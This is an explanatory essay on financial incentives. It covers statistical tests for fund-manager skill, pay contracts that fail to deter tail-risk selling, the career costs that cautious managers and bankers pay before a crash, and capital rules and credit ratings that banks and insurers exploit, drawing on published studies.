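*A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) proposes a test of skill. An investor adjusts a fund's returns for movements in the market and compounds what remains. She accepts that the manager has skill, at the usual 5% significance level, only if $1 has grown to at least $20. A standard statistical test assumes that returns follow a bell curve and don't depend on one another, so it gave false confidence in a made-up fund that sold tail risk.

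The new test resists this trick but takes decades to pass. A manager who beats the benchmark by 8% a year needs 39 years to turn $1 into $20, and one who beats it by 3% needs 101 years. Noe and Young (2012), in *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, used Bayes' rule and got a similar figure. An investor who initially thinks a manager is equally likely to be skilled or an imitator needs to see about 38 years of 8% excess returns to be 95% sure the manager is skilled.

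Foster and colleagues also made a more powerful version of the test, which calculates what the returns would have been with various amounts of borrowing. They tried it on Berkshire Hathaway, an investment company known for its excellent long-run returns. An unskilled company would have had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so well. But they had picked Berkshire because of its record. If it was the best of 500 stocks, that probability has to be multiplied by 500, which raises it to 0.475, and the evidence of skill is no longer statistically significant.

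Hardly any investor will wait 38 years, so most have to choose a manager on weaker evidence. Foster and Young feared that imitators would then drive out skilled managers, much as bad used cars drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. Setting up a fund costs little compared with the possible fees.

### Postponed bonuses, clawbacks and penalties

Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, looked for a contract that would keep imitators away, so that investors would not need to identify them. They found that imitators could still capture a sizable part of the fees meant for skilled managers, even with postponed pay, clawbacks or penalties.

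Noe and Young show why postponing bonuses does so little. Their imaginary trader, McCoy, invests $500 million of a bank's money in the S&P 500. Once a year he sells options that entitle their buyers to the whole fund if the index falls below a set level by the end of the month, which has a 5% chance of happening. Otherwise, he beats the index by 5% that year and gets a fifth of the difference, $5 million, as a bonus.

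Suppose the bank makes him wait five years and then pays him a fifth of his total outperformance. He has a 77% chance of lasting that long without a crash, and if he does, he will be 28% ahead of the index and receive a bonus of about $28 million. Five yearly bonuses would total $25 million, but he would keep any paid before a crash. His expected pay is between $21 million and $22 million under either plan, so the delay doesn't reduce it.

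Delaying the fee much longer doesn't remove the incentive either. Foster and Young consider a manager who receives no fee for ten years and then takes a fifth of the fund's excess return. If the benchmark doubles in that time and he fakes returns of 3% a year above it on a $100 million fund, he has a 74% chance of collecting $13.8 million.

A clawback lets an employer take back a bonus if later results are bad. In practice this is much like postponing the bonus, since it puts past pay at risk for a set period, and a manager who gets through it without a crash keeps everything.

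Investors could instead require the manager to keep his own money in the fund, but he could cancel out that exposure with private trades elsewhere. Even if investors could prevent those trades, selling options at a fair price would not change the average value of his stake, so a manager who is indifferent to risk would have no financial reason to avoid it. A more cautious manager would fake skill less, but Foster and Young expect that he would usually still fake some.

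Some banks have proposed paying bonuses in bonds that turn into shares if the bank gets into trouble. Noe and Young object that a riskier bank has to pay more interest on these bonds. The interest compensates the managers for the added risk, so in Noe and Young's example they still earn more by taking more risk.

Penalties look more promising because they make the imitator pay for a crash. To be sure of collecting, investors would have to ask for the money in advance. Suppose the benchmark returns zero, and a manager runs a $100 million fund for ten years after leaving a $20 million deposit, which he loses if the fund crashes. If he beats the benchmark by 3% a year, the fund gains 34.4%, and his fee is a fifth of that gain, or $6.9 million.

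An imitator has a 74.4% chance of earning the $6.9 million and a 25.6% chance of losing the $20 million. His expected gain and expected loss are both about $5.1 million, so he breaks even, and a larger deposit would deter him. But a skilled manager could have earned the same $6.9 million by investing the $20 million herself at 34.4%, so a larger deposit would deter her too.

The same thing happens with any other numbers. Let X be the total factor by which the fund beats its benchmark, F the fee and D the deposit. The imitator takes the job if

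F/X > D(1 − 1/X)

and the skilled manager takes it if F > D(X − 1). Multiplying the first condition by X gives the second.

The proof assumes that the imitator is indifferent to risk and that the deposit earns only the benchmark return while investors hold it. Noe and Young write that only severe personal penalties work, which seems to contradict the proof. Both claims can be true if the penalty is something like prison rather than a deposit, because prison would not tie up money that a skilled manager could invest. But real skilled managers sometimes have bad luck, and McCoy has broken no law as long as he doesn't try to hide what he is doing.

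In *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young conclude that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers based on past returns alone. Postponed bonuses and clawbacks will not end the gaming unless investors also learn about managers' positions and strategies. Anyone who saw Oz's positions would notice at once that a single event could wipe out the fund. But disclosure has limits, because a manager can replicate an option with ordinary share trades. Foster and Young also thought it extremely hard to design a risk measure that managers could not get around with derivatives.

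### Adjusting the date of pay

Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, are more hopeful about contracts. In their model, neither a manager nor her investors initially know how skilled she is, and both learn from her returns. Investors add money until they expect only a fair return after fees, so her income depends on her reputation. She can also secretly make trades that add nothing on average but may improve her record for a while.

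Makarov and Plantin let the fund manager choose any pattern of gains and losses for these trades. In a simplified version of the model, they prove that her best choice is hidden tail risk. She sells disaster insurance and adds random noise to the premiums so that investors can't work out what she is doing.

Impatient managers are the most tempted to sell tail risk, because the boost to their reputation is temporary. The temptation is also greater when a skilled manager could apply her talent to a much larger fund, and when skill normally produces high returns for little risk, because investors then react strongly to a good record. Managers who showed early promise and then disappointed are especially likely to gamble.

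Many hedge funds have a high-water mark, which means that after a loss the manager earns no performance fee until the fund passes its previous peak. In the model, a high-water mark is enough to prevent gambling if investors never add or withdraw money in response to results, but generally not if they do.

Makarov and Plantin propose a contract that postpones the manager's pay to a date that depends on her cumulative performance. The amount it promises her also changes, so that she never gains by leaving for another job. The contract works because gambling can mislead investors about her skill only for a time. They see this as support for the deferral and clawback schemes that regulators and banks had proposed, except that they would not fix the pay date in advance.

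Both models assume that investors can't see positions and that managers can arrange almost any bet, but the contract has a different purpose in each. Foster and Young want it to keep out people with no skill, including those who know they have none, and they judge it over a fixed number of years. Makarov and Plantin want it to stop a manager from gambling, and they allow the relationship to last until luck averages out. If a crash comes every 33 years, that could take longer than a career. Makarov and Plantin's contract is therefore more useful against gambles that fail within a few years than against the rarest losses.

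### Fees and tail risk in real hedge funds

Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2021), in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, estimated what 5,917 hedge funds charged between 1995 and 2016. Contracts set the performance fee at 19% of profits on average, but investors paid $113 billion in performance fees on total profits of $228 billion, or about 50%.

Part of the gap arose because a loss in one fund doesn't reduce the fee an investor owes to another. The rest came from fees on gains that the same funds later lost. High-water marks should have protected investors from this, but many investors withdrew their money after a loss, and many managers closed their funds. Each quarter, 7 to 9% of funds that were 10% or more below their previous peak closed, compared with about 3% or less of funds above it.

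Almost half the funds (2,767) made no profit over their lifetimes, but their managers still collected performance fees averaging 0.79% of assets a year. From 1995 to the end of 2008, the funds in the sample together lost $1.3 billion, while their managers earned nearly $52 billion in performance fees.

These figures are estimates, because funds report returns after fees and Ben-David and colleagues had to work backwards from those. They also include losses of every kind. A manager who honestly picked shares and had good years before bad ones would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the fees alone how much of the lost profit came from selling tail risk.

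Jiang and Kelly measured tail risk more directly in 6,252 funds from 1994 to 2009. Each month they estimated the risk of a crash from the most extreme daily falls in individual American shares, then calculated how each fund's returns moved with that risk. A one-standard-deviation rise in the risk was associated with an annualized fall of 2.88% in the value of hedge funds as a group.

Funds that did badly in the 1998 crisis tended to do badly again in the crisis of 2007 and 2008. For every extra 1% that a fund lost in the first crisis, its return in the second was on average 0.56% lower. This comparison leaves out funds that the first crisis destroyed. The most exposed funds were often young, and their managers often had none of their own money invested in them. This is what one would expect if some managers were selling tail risk to build up a record at their clients' expense.

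Agarwal and colleagues studied funds that invest mainly in shares, using data from 1994 to 2012. They measured tail risk by combining how often a fund's worst months coincided with the market's worst months and how large the losses were. They found more tail risk in funds where the performance fee gave the manager a stronger incentive and in funds with poor past results. The second finding fits Makarov and Plantin's prediction about managers who disappoint.

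But some managers seem to have seen the danger coming. In October 2008, the funds had significantly less tail risk than if they had kept the shares they owned before the crisis. They had sold some of the shares most sensitive to crashes and bought more puts.

In both studies, the most exposed funds also earned more than the least exposed. In *Do Hedge Funds Exploit Rare Disaster Concerns?*, Gao, Gao and Song (2012) challenge the idea that high returns come mainly from this exposure. They used put prices from 1996 to 2010 to build an index of the cost of insurance against extreme market falls, and ranked funds by how strongly their returns rose with this index. The top tenth of funds went on to beat the bottom tenth by 0.96% a month, even though they were less exposed to disasters. The gap was even larger in stressful periods, including the 2008 crisis.

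Gao and colleagues attribute this to skill in selling insurance to frightened people. After a shock, the price of protection rises far more than later losses justify, and a good manager can tell when buyers are overpaying. The funds might instead have been buying insurance before the shock, which would also make their returns rise with the index. To test this, they removed likely buyers from the funds that trade in credit, and the effect became stronger.

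These managers did well in 2008, so it is hard to argue that they were selling tail risk and had not yet been through a crash. But Gao and colleagues had no data on the funds' positions, so they had to infer both the strategy and the skill from returns.

### Exposure and intent

A fund's exposure to crashes doesn't prove that its manager meant to deceive anyone. Foster and Young distinguish a con artist, who knows he can't beat the market, from an unskilled manager who sincerely believes he can. The usual fee gives both a reason to choose strategies with a small chance of a large loss, and their investors do equally badly. Noe and Young add that a trader like McCoy may have found options that pay more than their risk justifies. He differs from an imitator only in the true chance of a crash, which his bank can't estimate from a few years of returns.

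The hedge fund studies can't settle the matter either. The higher returns of funds exposed to tail risk may be fair compensation for insurance that some clients knowingly sold. Young managers may have no money in their funds because they haven't had time to earn much. And a manager who understands and dislikes the risk may still sell crash insurance if he expects clients to dismiss him for falling behind.

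## Why cautious managers and bankers lose ground before a crash

A manager who refuses to sell crash insurance can lose his clients long before a crash comes. Suppose a cautious fund and a tail-selling fund start with $100 each and earn the same returns as the example pair. At the end of every year, clients move 10% of the cautious fund's money to the tail-selling fund. After ten ordinary years, the cautious fund holds only 14% of the combined money, compared with 43% if nobody had moved. If the tail-selling fund then loses 90% in year eleven, the two funds together have about $85 left, instead of the $174 they would have had if clients had stayed put.

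### Withdrawals after a loss

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives the best-known account of why this happens. Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing where it is expensive. It can lose money, though textbooks describe it as free of risk, because the price gap can widen before it closes. Arbitrageurs mostly trade with other people's money, and their clients, who don't understand the trade well enough to judge it, see only that it is losing money.

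In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the price is certain to return to its true value eventually, so a manager who can hold on until then can't lose. In their numerical example, scaled up here, a company is worth $100 million, but pessimistic traders are selling its shares. Managers with $20 million buy in, which brings the price to $90 million. Then the pessimism deepens and the price falls to $76.4 million. The managers lose about $3 million, and their clients, who withdraw 20 cents for every dollar lost, take out another $0.6 million. The managers have to sell some of their shares, even though the profit from keeping them has risen from 11% to 31%. If clients had topped the funds back up to $20 million, the price would have fallen only to $80 million.

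A manager who bets against an overpriced market also loses clients as prices rise, because he is losing their money, even though the higher prices make his bet more attractive.

Shleifer and Vishny think clients have reason to leave after a bad year, because they can't tell whether the loss came from noise, a mispricing that got worse, or a bad manager. They consider the objections that withdrawals take time, that a diversified fund won't lose on everything at once, and that some hedge funds lock up clients' money for one to three years. They reply that long lock-ups are uncommon because clients fear getting stuck with a bad manager, and that lenders usually want their money back at once when collateral loses value. They accept that managers with their own resources could step in, but expect most of these managers to have committed their money by the time prices are furthest from true value.

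Caution is a disadvantage in the model only because a cautious fund disappoints investors more often than a tail seller does. In the example pair, the cautious fund trails its rival in 97 years out of 100. A tail seller would face the same withdrawals after a crash.

### Failing with the crowd

Managers also have their own jobs to think about. Economists use "career concerns" to mean the effect of worries about future employment on present decisions.

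Suppose a firm dismisses any manager who trails his peers for three years in a row, and nearly all of those peers sell tail risk. A manager who doesn't sell it has a 91% chance of losing his job at the end of the third year, because that is the chance of three years without a crash. If he joins them, he never trails, and when the crash comes they all lose together. In Scharfstein and Stein's 1990 model of herding, an employer blames a manager's mistake partly on bad luck if other managers made it too, but takes it as a sign of poor judgment if he made it alone.

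Keynes observed in 1936 that failing conventionally harms a reputation less than succeeding unconventionally. According to the blog post *Tony Dye* (2008), Dye, a British fund manager, took wry comfort from the remark.

### Tony Dye and Julian Robertson

Tony Dye was chief investment officer of Phillips & Drew, a London firm that managed more than £60 billion at its peak. In 1995, when the FTSE 100 was approaching 4,000, he began to argue that British shares were too expensive. By 1996 he was moving large sums of clients' money into cash, but shares kept rising. By 1999 the firm ranked 66th out of 67 British institutional managers and was losing clients fast, according to The Independent's *Tony Dye* (2008).

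The Independent reported that Phillips & Drew sacked Dye in February 2000, but a Telegraph obituary, quoted in *Tony Dye RIP*, says he took "early retirement" in March, by which time the firm's funds had shrunk to less than £35 billion. Marshall reported in *Cold comfort for Dr Doom* that Dye's bosses at UBS, which owned the firm, denied easing him out. According to Coggan's *Tony Dye* (2005), the market turned down within a month of his departure. In March 2003 the FTSE fell below 3,300, lower than when Dye first called it overvalued, but a client who followed him into cash in 1996 had to wait about seven years for that.

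Julian Robertson closed his six Tiger hedge funds on March 30, 2000, less than three weeks after the technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked. He had bet on cheap, unfashionable "value" shares while investors rushed into internet stocks, as Karchmer reported that day in *Tiger Management closes*. In a letter to clients, Tiger Management (2000) recalled starting in 1980 with $8.8 million, earning 31.7% a year after fees, and reaching $21 billion in 1998. At that rate, the original money would have grown to only about $1.25 billion, so most of the rest must have come from clients attracted by the record. Selection had strongly favored Robertson until then, but from August 1998 clients withdrew $7.7 billion.

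Tiger is a weaker example of punished caution than it seems. Fortune (2022) reports that clients began leaving after a losing bet on the yen in 1998, and that assets fell by $15 billion to $6 billion in 18 months. Withdrawals account for about half of that fall, so losses were roughly $7 billion. Robertson was right about internet stocks, but his clients also had ordinary reasons to leave, such as the yen loss.

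### Cautious managers who were wrong

People remember Dye and Robertson partly because the market fell so soon after they left. Far fewer remember Martin Gray, whose bearish Miton fund returned 16.5% over five years while British shares returned 91.4%, according to a Trustnet article from around 2014 that compared him with Dye. Dye's later record was mixed. In 2002 he predicted that British homes would lose at least 30% of their value, but they had not by the time he died in March 2008. His hedge fund, which had attracted about $400 million, had shrunk to $70 million a year before his death.

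Selling early is also expensive. If shares return 10% a year and cash returns 4%, a manager who moves to cash seven years too soon needs shares to fall by 32% to catch up with one who stayed invested. His clients can be right to leave even if the crash eventually comes.

Broader data support parts of the mechanism. Shleifer and Vishny cite Ippolito (1992) and Warther (1995) as evidence that clients withdraw money from mutual funds after poor performance. Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, found that young managers were more likely than older ones to lose their jobs after poor results, and that they held more conventional portfolios. This fits the idea that managers without an established reputation invest much as their peers do. But clients and employers in these studies reacted to poor results of every kind, including those of reckless managers. None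 of the studies counted the managers who lost their jobs for being cautious and were later proved right, or compared them with those who were proved wrong.

### Rankings and risk-taking in experiments

Some cautious managers may take more risk to keep their jobs. In a draft of *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016) tested how 204 finance professionals behaved when they could see that they had fallen behind. Each started with €90 and invested over eight rounds. A safe asset paid 1.5% a round. A risky one paid 3.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9%, and participants could borrow to invest up to twice their money in it. One in five participants received their final sum in cash.

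Some of the professionals played without learning how anyone else was doing. Others saw an anonymous table after each round that ranked their group of six by wealth, though rank had no effect on pay. The first group put an average of 87.8% of their money in the risky asset, and the second group put in 104.1%. People in first place invested about 95% whether or not they saw a table. People in the bottom half who saw the table invested 116 to 120%, around 30 percentage points more than those in the same positions who didn't see one.

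In a third version, only the top three in each group got paid. Average risk-taking rose a little further, to 110.8%, but the difference from the unpaid ranking was not statistically significant. The published version, by Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), expanded this experiment to 252 professionals and again found that those who fell behind took more risk. Students did so only when their pay depended on their rank. Pride seems to be enough to motivate professionals, even without an audience. *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2019) found that publicly naming winners or losers made little difference to how much risk participants took.

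The risky asset in these experiments was an ordinary volatile investment with a higher average return to compensate for the risk. A later experiment came closer to tail selling. In *Delegated investment decisions and rankings*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2020) offered 805 American professionals a choice between a sure $2.25 and a gamble with the same average payoff, which had a 75% chance of winning $9 and a 25% chance of losing $18. The computer randomly assigned each participant a place in a table of six, and some participants were investing money that real clients had paid in themselves.

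| Whose money, and how the professional was paid | Top half choosing the gamble | Bottom half choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Own money | 50% | 62% |
| Client's money, same gains and losses as the client | 50% | 60% |
| The same, with an on-screen reminder of the client | 56% | 64% |
| Client's money, flat fee of $45 | 61% | 60% |

Professionals near the bottom of the ranking also gambled more with clients' money, even though their low rank was pure chance. Under a flat fee, the bottom and top halves gambled at similar rates, but about 60% of all the professionals gambled. Kirchler and colleagues call the evidence on flat fees tentative.

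A loss that comes one time in four isn't rare, and everyone in the experiment knew the odds. The choice also doesn't show whether people who were behind liked the frequent small gains or wanted more risk. An earlier experiment by Dijk and co-authors, which Kirchler and colleagues describe, is more informative because its assets differed mainly in the shape of their returns. Students who were behind mostly bought assets with a small chance of a very large gain, while those who were ahead mainly chose assets with a small chance of a very large loss. If professionals do the same, a league table would tempt its leaders to take on tail risk to protect their position, while those at the bottom would seek a small chance of a large gain.

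### Bankers before 2008

Bankers worry about falling behind as well. In July 2007 Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, told the Financial Times that things would get complicated when the music stopped, but that while it was playing "you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about loans for corporate buyouts, and he later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, that no bank could have walked away from that lending on its own. Prince resigned in November 2007 as Citigroup's losses mounted, but those losses came mainly from mortgages, so his remark doesn't explain the bank's collapse in value.

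The commission's 2011 report also describes people inside banks who objected. Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer of Lehman Brothers, said the bank was pushing too hard and that it moved her to a policy job dealing with regulators. Richard Bowen, a senior underwriter at Citigroup, warned managers that a large share of the mortgages the bank was buying didn't meet its own standards. He told the commission that he then went from supervising 220 people to two.

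Investigators looked for ignored warnings at Lehman and Citigroup because Lehman had failed and Citigroup had needed a rescue. Nobody held similar investigations for risk officers who warned of losses that never came, so we can't tell from these cases how often banks were wrong to overrule their risk officers.

### Does competition make banks riskier?

If bankers took risks because rivals did, more competition should make banks more dangerous. Many economists believe this, but for a different reason. An established bank can expect years of future profits, known as its charter value, and it loses them if it fails. Suppose a banker can take a gamble that adds $3 million in 97% of years and destroys the bank in the other 3%, with depositors or their insurer bearing the remaining losses. If the charter is worth V, the gamble pays when

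0.97 × $3 million > 0.03 × V

which means when V is below $97 million. A bank with a charter worth $150 million will refuse. If new rivals cut that to $50 million, it will accept.

Boyd and De Nicolo argued in 2005 that competition can also make banks safer. When banks compete for borrowers, interest rates on loans fall. A business that owes less interest has less reason to gamble with the money, so it is more likely to repay the loan.

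Martinez-Miera and Repullo pointed out that this argument leaves out the income a bank earns on loans that borrowers repay. Lower rates also reduce that income, which covers the bank's losses on loans that default. To see how the two effects combine, suppose a bank has no capital of its own, pays depositors 2%, and loses half of any loan that defaults.

| Interest rate on loans | Loans that default in a typical year | Defaults that would make the bank fail |
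|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8% | 16% |
| 8% | 3% | 10% |
| 4% | 2% | 4% |

At a loan rate of 12%, the bank can survive twice its usual number of defaults. When competition brings the rate down to 8%, borrowers become so much safer that the bank can survive more than three times the usual number. At 4% the borrowers are safer still, but the bank's margin is so thin that a little less than twice the usual number would make it fail. Martinez-Miera and Repullo found that the risk of bank failure generally follows this U shape, falling as competition first increases and rising once there is a lot of it.

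Both sides may therefore be right about different markets. However, Arping (2014), in *Does Competition Make Banks More Risk-Seeking?*, notes that the charter value argument would puzzle many bankers, who would expect thin margins to make them more careful. In his model, competition for deposits can have that effect, because a bank close to failure has less room for reckless lending. It still fails more often, because the thinner margin raises the risk of failure more than the extra care lowers it. Banks facing strong competition also have less reason to build up capital as a buffer.

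Arping cites in support a 2009 study by Berger, Klapper and Turk-Ariss, in which banks with more market power sometimes had riskier loans but tended to be less fragile, partly because they held more capital. A regulator who sees loans getting safer as competition increases could therefore wrongly conclude that the banks are getting safer too.

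## Ratings and capital rules that reward risk they do not measure

A bank's recent profits are a poor guide to its safety, so regulators rely mostly on official measures of risk, such as credit ratings. Banks and insurers compete for returns under rules based on these measures. Among assets with the same official risk, the buyer gains most from the one with the highest yield, and the extra yield often compensates for a risk that the measure leaves out.

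### What a risk weight does

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The international standards known as the Basel accords have traditionally required capital of about 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that counts each asset according to its officially assigned risk. For example, $100 of assets needs $8 of capital at a risk weight of 100%, but only $1.60 at a weight of 20%.

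The first Basel accord, in 1988, gave every commercial loan a risk weight of 100%, however risky the borrower. The second, adopted in 2004, allowed a weight of 20% for highly rated securities (Meiselman, Nagel and Purnanandam, 2023, *Judging Banks' Risk by the Profits They Report*).

Suppose a bank can buy $100 of any of three assets. Its margin is what the asset earns above the bank's borrowing cost.

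| Asset | Capital needed | Margin a year | Margin as a share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan, 100% weight | $8.00 | $1.00 | 12.5% |
| Security A, 20% weight | $1.60 | $0.50 | 31% |
| Security B, 20% weight | $1.60 | $0.80 | 50% |

Security B might pay 30 cents a year more than A because it has a 0.5% chance each year of losing 60% of its $100 value. The average loss from that risk is also 30 cents a year, so B is no better than A overall. But if the bank owns nothing else, its owners can lose only their $1.60, and its lenders or a deposit insurer bear the other $58.40. The owners collect the extra 30 cents in almost every year without putting up more capital than A would require.

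### Insurers and the highest-yielding bonds

American insurers are a good test of this because their capital requirements depend directly on ratings. Rating agencies grade bonds from AAA, the safest, down through AA, A and BBB to C. In the years before and after the 2008 crisis, an insurer needed 30 cents of capital for every $100 of bonds rated A or better, 96 cents for bonds rated BBB, and $16.96 for bonds rated CCC.

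Becker and Ivashina (2012), in *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market*, compared insurers' purchases of new bonds with those of mutual funds and pension funds, which had no such capital requirements. Insurers preferred safer ratings overall but riskier bonds within a rating group. Becker (2013) reports that among bonds rated A or better, which all needed the same 30 cents of capital, insurers held 72% of the lowest-yielding quarter and 88% of the highest-yielding quarter between 2004 and mid-2007.

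Market prices reflected differences in risk that the official measure missed. Becker and Ivashina looked at the price of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. Among bonds rated A or better, the quarter of bonds with the most expensive swaps had a 6% chance of falling into a lower capital category within three months, compared with 1% for the quarter with the cheapest swaps.

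Insurers' preference for these bonds remained after Becker and Ivashina controlled for the size, duration, rating and year of each issue. Insurers usually hold bonds for years, so they might have accepted ones that are hard to sell in exchange for a higher yield, but a fixed preference of this kind can't explain why the pattern disappeared in the second half of 2007 and came back two years later. Skill at picking bonds doesn't explain it either, because the bonds insurers favored earned no more than others and moved more with the market.

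Insurers with less spare capital bought more of the high-yielding bonds, as one would expect if they were trying to save capital. The insurers that had bought the most also lost more of their stock market value in the crisis. Their accounts had shown little sign of the risk before then, because an insurer records a bond's promised yield as income as long as the bond doesn't default.

### How pooling loans moves risk into the tail

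Before 2008, banks greatly increased the supply of highly rated securities by making them out of riskier loans. They pooled the loans and sold claims on the pool, called tranches, which were ranked by priority. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only when the junior one has nothing left.

In *The Economics of Structured Finance*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008) give the example of two bonds. Each has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A junior claim on the pair pays $1 only if both bonds pay, and a senior claim pays $1 unless both default.

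The chance that both default depends on how closely the defaults are linked. If p is each bond's chance of default and ρ is the correlation between defaults, it is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

| How the bonds default | Senior claim fails | Junior claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independently (ρ = 0) | 1% | 19% |
| With a correlation of 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| Always together (ρ = 1) | 10% | 10% |

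The two figures in each row add up to 20% because pooling doesn't change the expected loss on the bonds. Pooling only divides the loss differently, so that the senior claim fails only when every bond in the pool defaults. If an agency assumes that defaults are independent when they actually happen together, it will understate the senior claim's risk tenfold.

Banks could also repeat the process. If defaults are independent, a junior claim fails 19% of the time, so it would get a poor rating. But if a bank pools two junior claims from separate pairs of bonds, the new senior claim fails only 3.6% of the time (0.19²), which makes it look much safer than the original bonds. If all four bonds always default together, however, its chance of failure is again 10%.

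Coval and colleagues simulated a more realistic case with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and its rating would have been just below BBB. The senior tranche, which made up 88% of each pool, took only losses above 12% of the pool's value and qualified for an AAA rating. The middle tranche took losses between 6% and 12% and qualified for the lowest BBB grade.

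They then combined the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and divided that into tranches too. Both its middle and senior tranches qualified for AAA. When they raised each bond's chance of default from 5% to 10%, the original senior tranches lost only 0.01% of their expected payoff, while the new pool's middle tranche lost half. The same error in estimating default risk could therefore cause very different losses on two securities rated AAA.

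Many actual mortgage securities were like the second kind. Bankers built them from the tranches of earlier pools, and the underlying loans often came from the same areas and years. Lenders made few mortgages to borrowers with poor credit before the late 1990s, so the agencies had little data on how often such loans would default together.

Competition also made the ratings worse. Whitmore's *Anticipating market model failure* describes how banks that pooled mortgages learned to exploit the agencies' models. The models favored pools with a high average credit score but did not account for how long borrowers had been using credit. Banks therefore sought out mortgages to recent immigrants, who could have high scores because they had never borrowed and so never missed a payment. Moody's, one of the main agencies, later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

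### Why the timing of a default matters

Even an accurate rating would have misled investors. A rating measures how likely a bond is to default and, for some agencies, how much its owner would then lose. It doesn't show whether the default would come in an ordinary year or in a depression.

Coval and colleagues compare a catastrophe bond that defaults after a hurricane with a security that defaults only if the stock market falls below a set level. Suppose each has a 1% chance a year of losing everything. If the hurricane has no effect on the wider economy, a fair yield for the first is about 1 point above the safe rate. If a dollar in a market crash is worth twice as much as usual, a fair yield for the second is about 2 points above the safe rate. A crash security that yields 1.5 points above the safe rate then looks better than a hurricane bond with the same rating, even though its yield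 is about half a point too low for its risk.

Senior tranches are much closer to the crash security. In a large pool, the bad luck of individual borrowers averages out, leaving mainly the risk of a severe downturn. Investors in these tranches were in effect selling insurance against a crash, like the put sellers described earlier, and many probably didn't know it. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008) found that many such securities offered far lower yields than other investments with similar payoffs.

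In the published version of their study, Becker and Ivashina (2015) show how this affects people whom others judge by ratings. They divide a bond's yield above the safe rate into three parts:

extra yield = expected default losses + risk premium + alpha

A risk premium is the extra return investors expect for holding assets that tend to lose money in bad times. Since a rating mostly reflects expected losses, a manager can beat other bonds with the same rating either through skill at finding underpriced ones or, without any skill, by buying bonds that pay a higher risk premium.

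Insurers kept buying tranches after the crisis. According to *Insurance companies and the growth of corporate loans securitization* (2022), their holdings of securities made from pools of corporate loans grew almost ninefold in a decade, to $125 billion in 2019. They preferred the middle tranches, rated AA to BBB, to the AAA ones. The growth is consistent with insurers seeking higher yields within the rules, but it doesn't show that they were underpaid for the risk they took.

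### Bank vehicles that kept the risk

Regulators let banks hold less capital when they passed risk on to outside investors. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied conduits, which let banks hold less capital without passing on the risk. A conduit was a separate company, set up by a bank, that bought assets lasting three to five years, many of them rated AAA. It paid for them by borrowing from money market funds, usually for 30 days or less, so it had to keep renewing the loans. By July 2007 conduits had borrowed $1.3 trillion.

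The lenders felt safe because the bank promised to repay them if the conduit couldn't. If the promise covered losses from defaults, regulators called it a credit guarantee and required as much capital as if the bank owned the assets, or $8 per $100. If it covered only a temporary shortage of cash, the bank needed at most 80 cents. Banks therefore wrote promises that qualified for the lower requirement but in practice protected lenders against defaults too. The promise lapsed if the assets defaulted, but the banks defined default so narrowly that the 30-day loans would almost always come due before that happened.

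American banks also had to pass a leverage test, which compares capital with total assets without applying risk weights. They could keep a conduit out of this test by selling notes whose buyers took on the conduit's expected loss, while the banks kept the risk of larger losses. Because defaults had been rare, the expected loss was tiny, and one industry estimate put these notes at about 0.1% of conduit assets.

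In August 2007 the money market funds stopped renewing their loans. By the end of 2008, conduits had repaid or were still servicing 97.5% of their short-term debt, and no lender with the cash-shortage guarantee had lost anything. The banks bore almost all the losses. The actual losses weren't public, so Acharya and colleagues assumed that the assets lost 5 to 15% of their value and estimated the losses at $68 billion to $204 billion.

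The banks earned very little for taking this risk. Two banks that reported their conduit income earned about 10 cents a year per $100 of assets. Acharya and colleagues estimate that holding the normal $8 of capital against that $100 would have cost 40 cents a year, so conduits made sense only because of the lower capital requirement. At 10 cents a year, covering a 5% loss would take 50 years of income.

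Other evidence points to the capital rules too. Banks with less capital relative to total assets set up more conduits with the guarantee that reduced their capital requirements, but not more with the guarantee that didn't. Spain and Portugal required full capital for both, and their banks set up no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, but a general taste for such investments would not easily explain all of this.

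### When banks measure their own risk

The second Basel accord also let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans, with regulators' approval. The aim was to require more capital for riskier loans within the same broad category, but a bank could now hold less capital by reporting a lower risk.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the new system's gradual introduction in Germany to test whether this affected the estimates. There, 45 banks adopted the system, but regulators approved their models one group of loans at a time, so for several years two banks could be lending to the same company under different rules. Both had to estimate the company's chance of default within a year, but the estimate affected only one bank's capital.

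Banks' estimates of default risk were 22 to 29% lower when they affected capital requirements than when they didn't, for the same company in the same year. That reduced the capital requirement by roughly 12.5 to 17.5%. The companies also defaulted more often than the banks' models predicted in every year from 2008 to 2012. For loans still under the old rules, the estimates were about right or slightly too high, so the recession alone can't explain the error. Behn and colleagues calculate that accurate estimates would have raised the banks' capital requirements by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

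The banks seem to have known which loans were risky. They charged an average interest rate of 8.8% on loans under the new system and 7.9% on the others. Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud, and found that they didn't simply lower a company's estimated risk when its loan moved to the new system. The error was larger in loans made after the reform than in those made just before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for a particular result on it.

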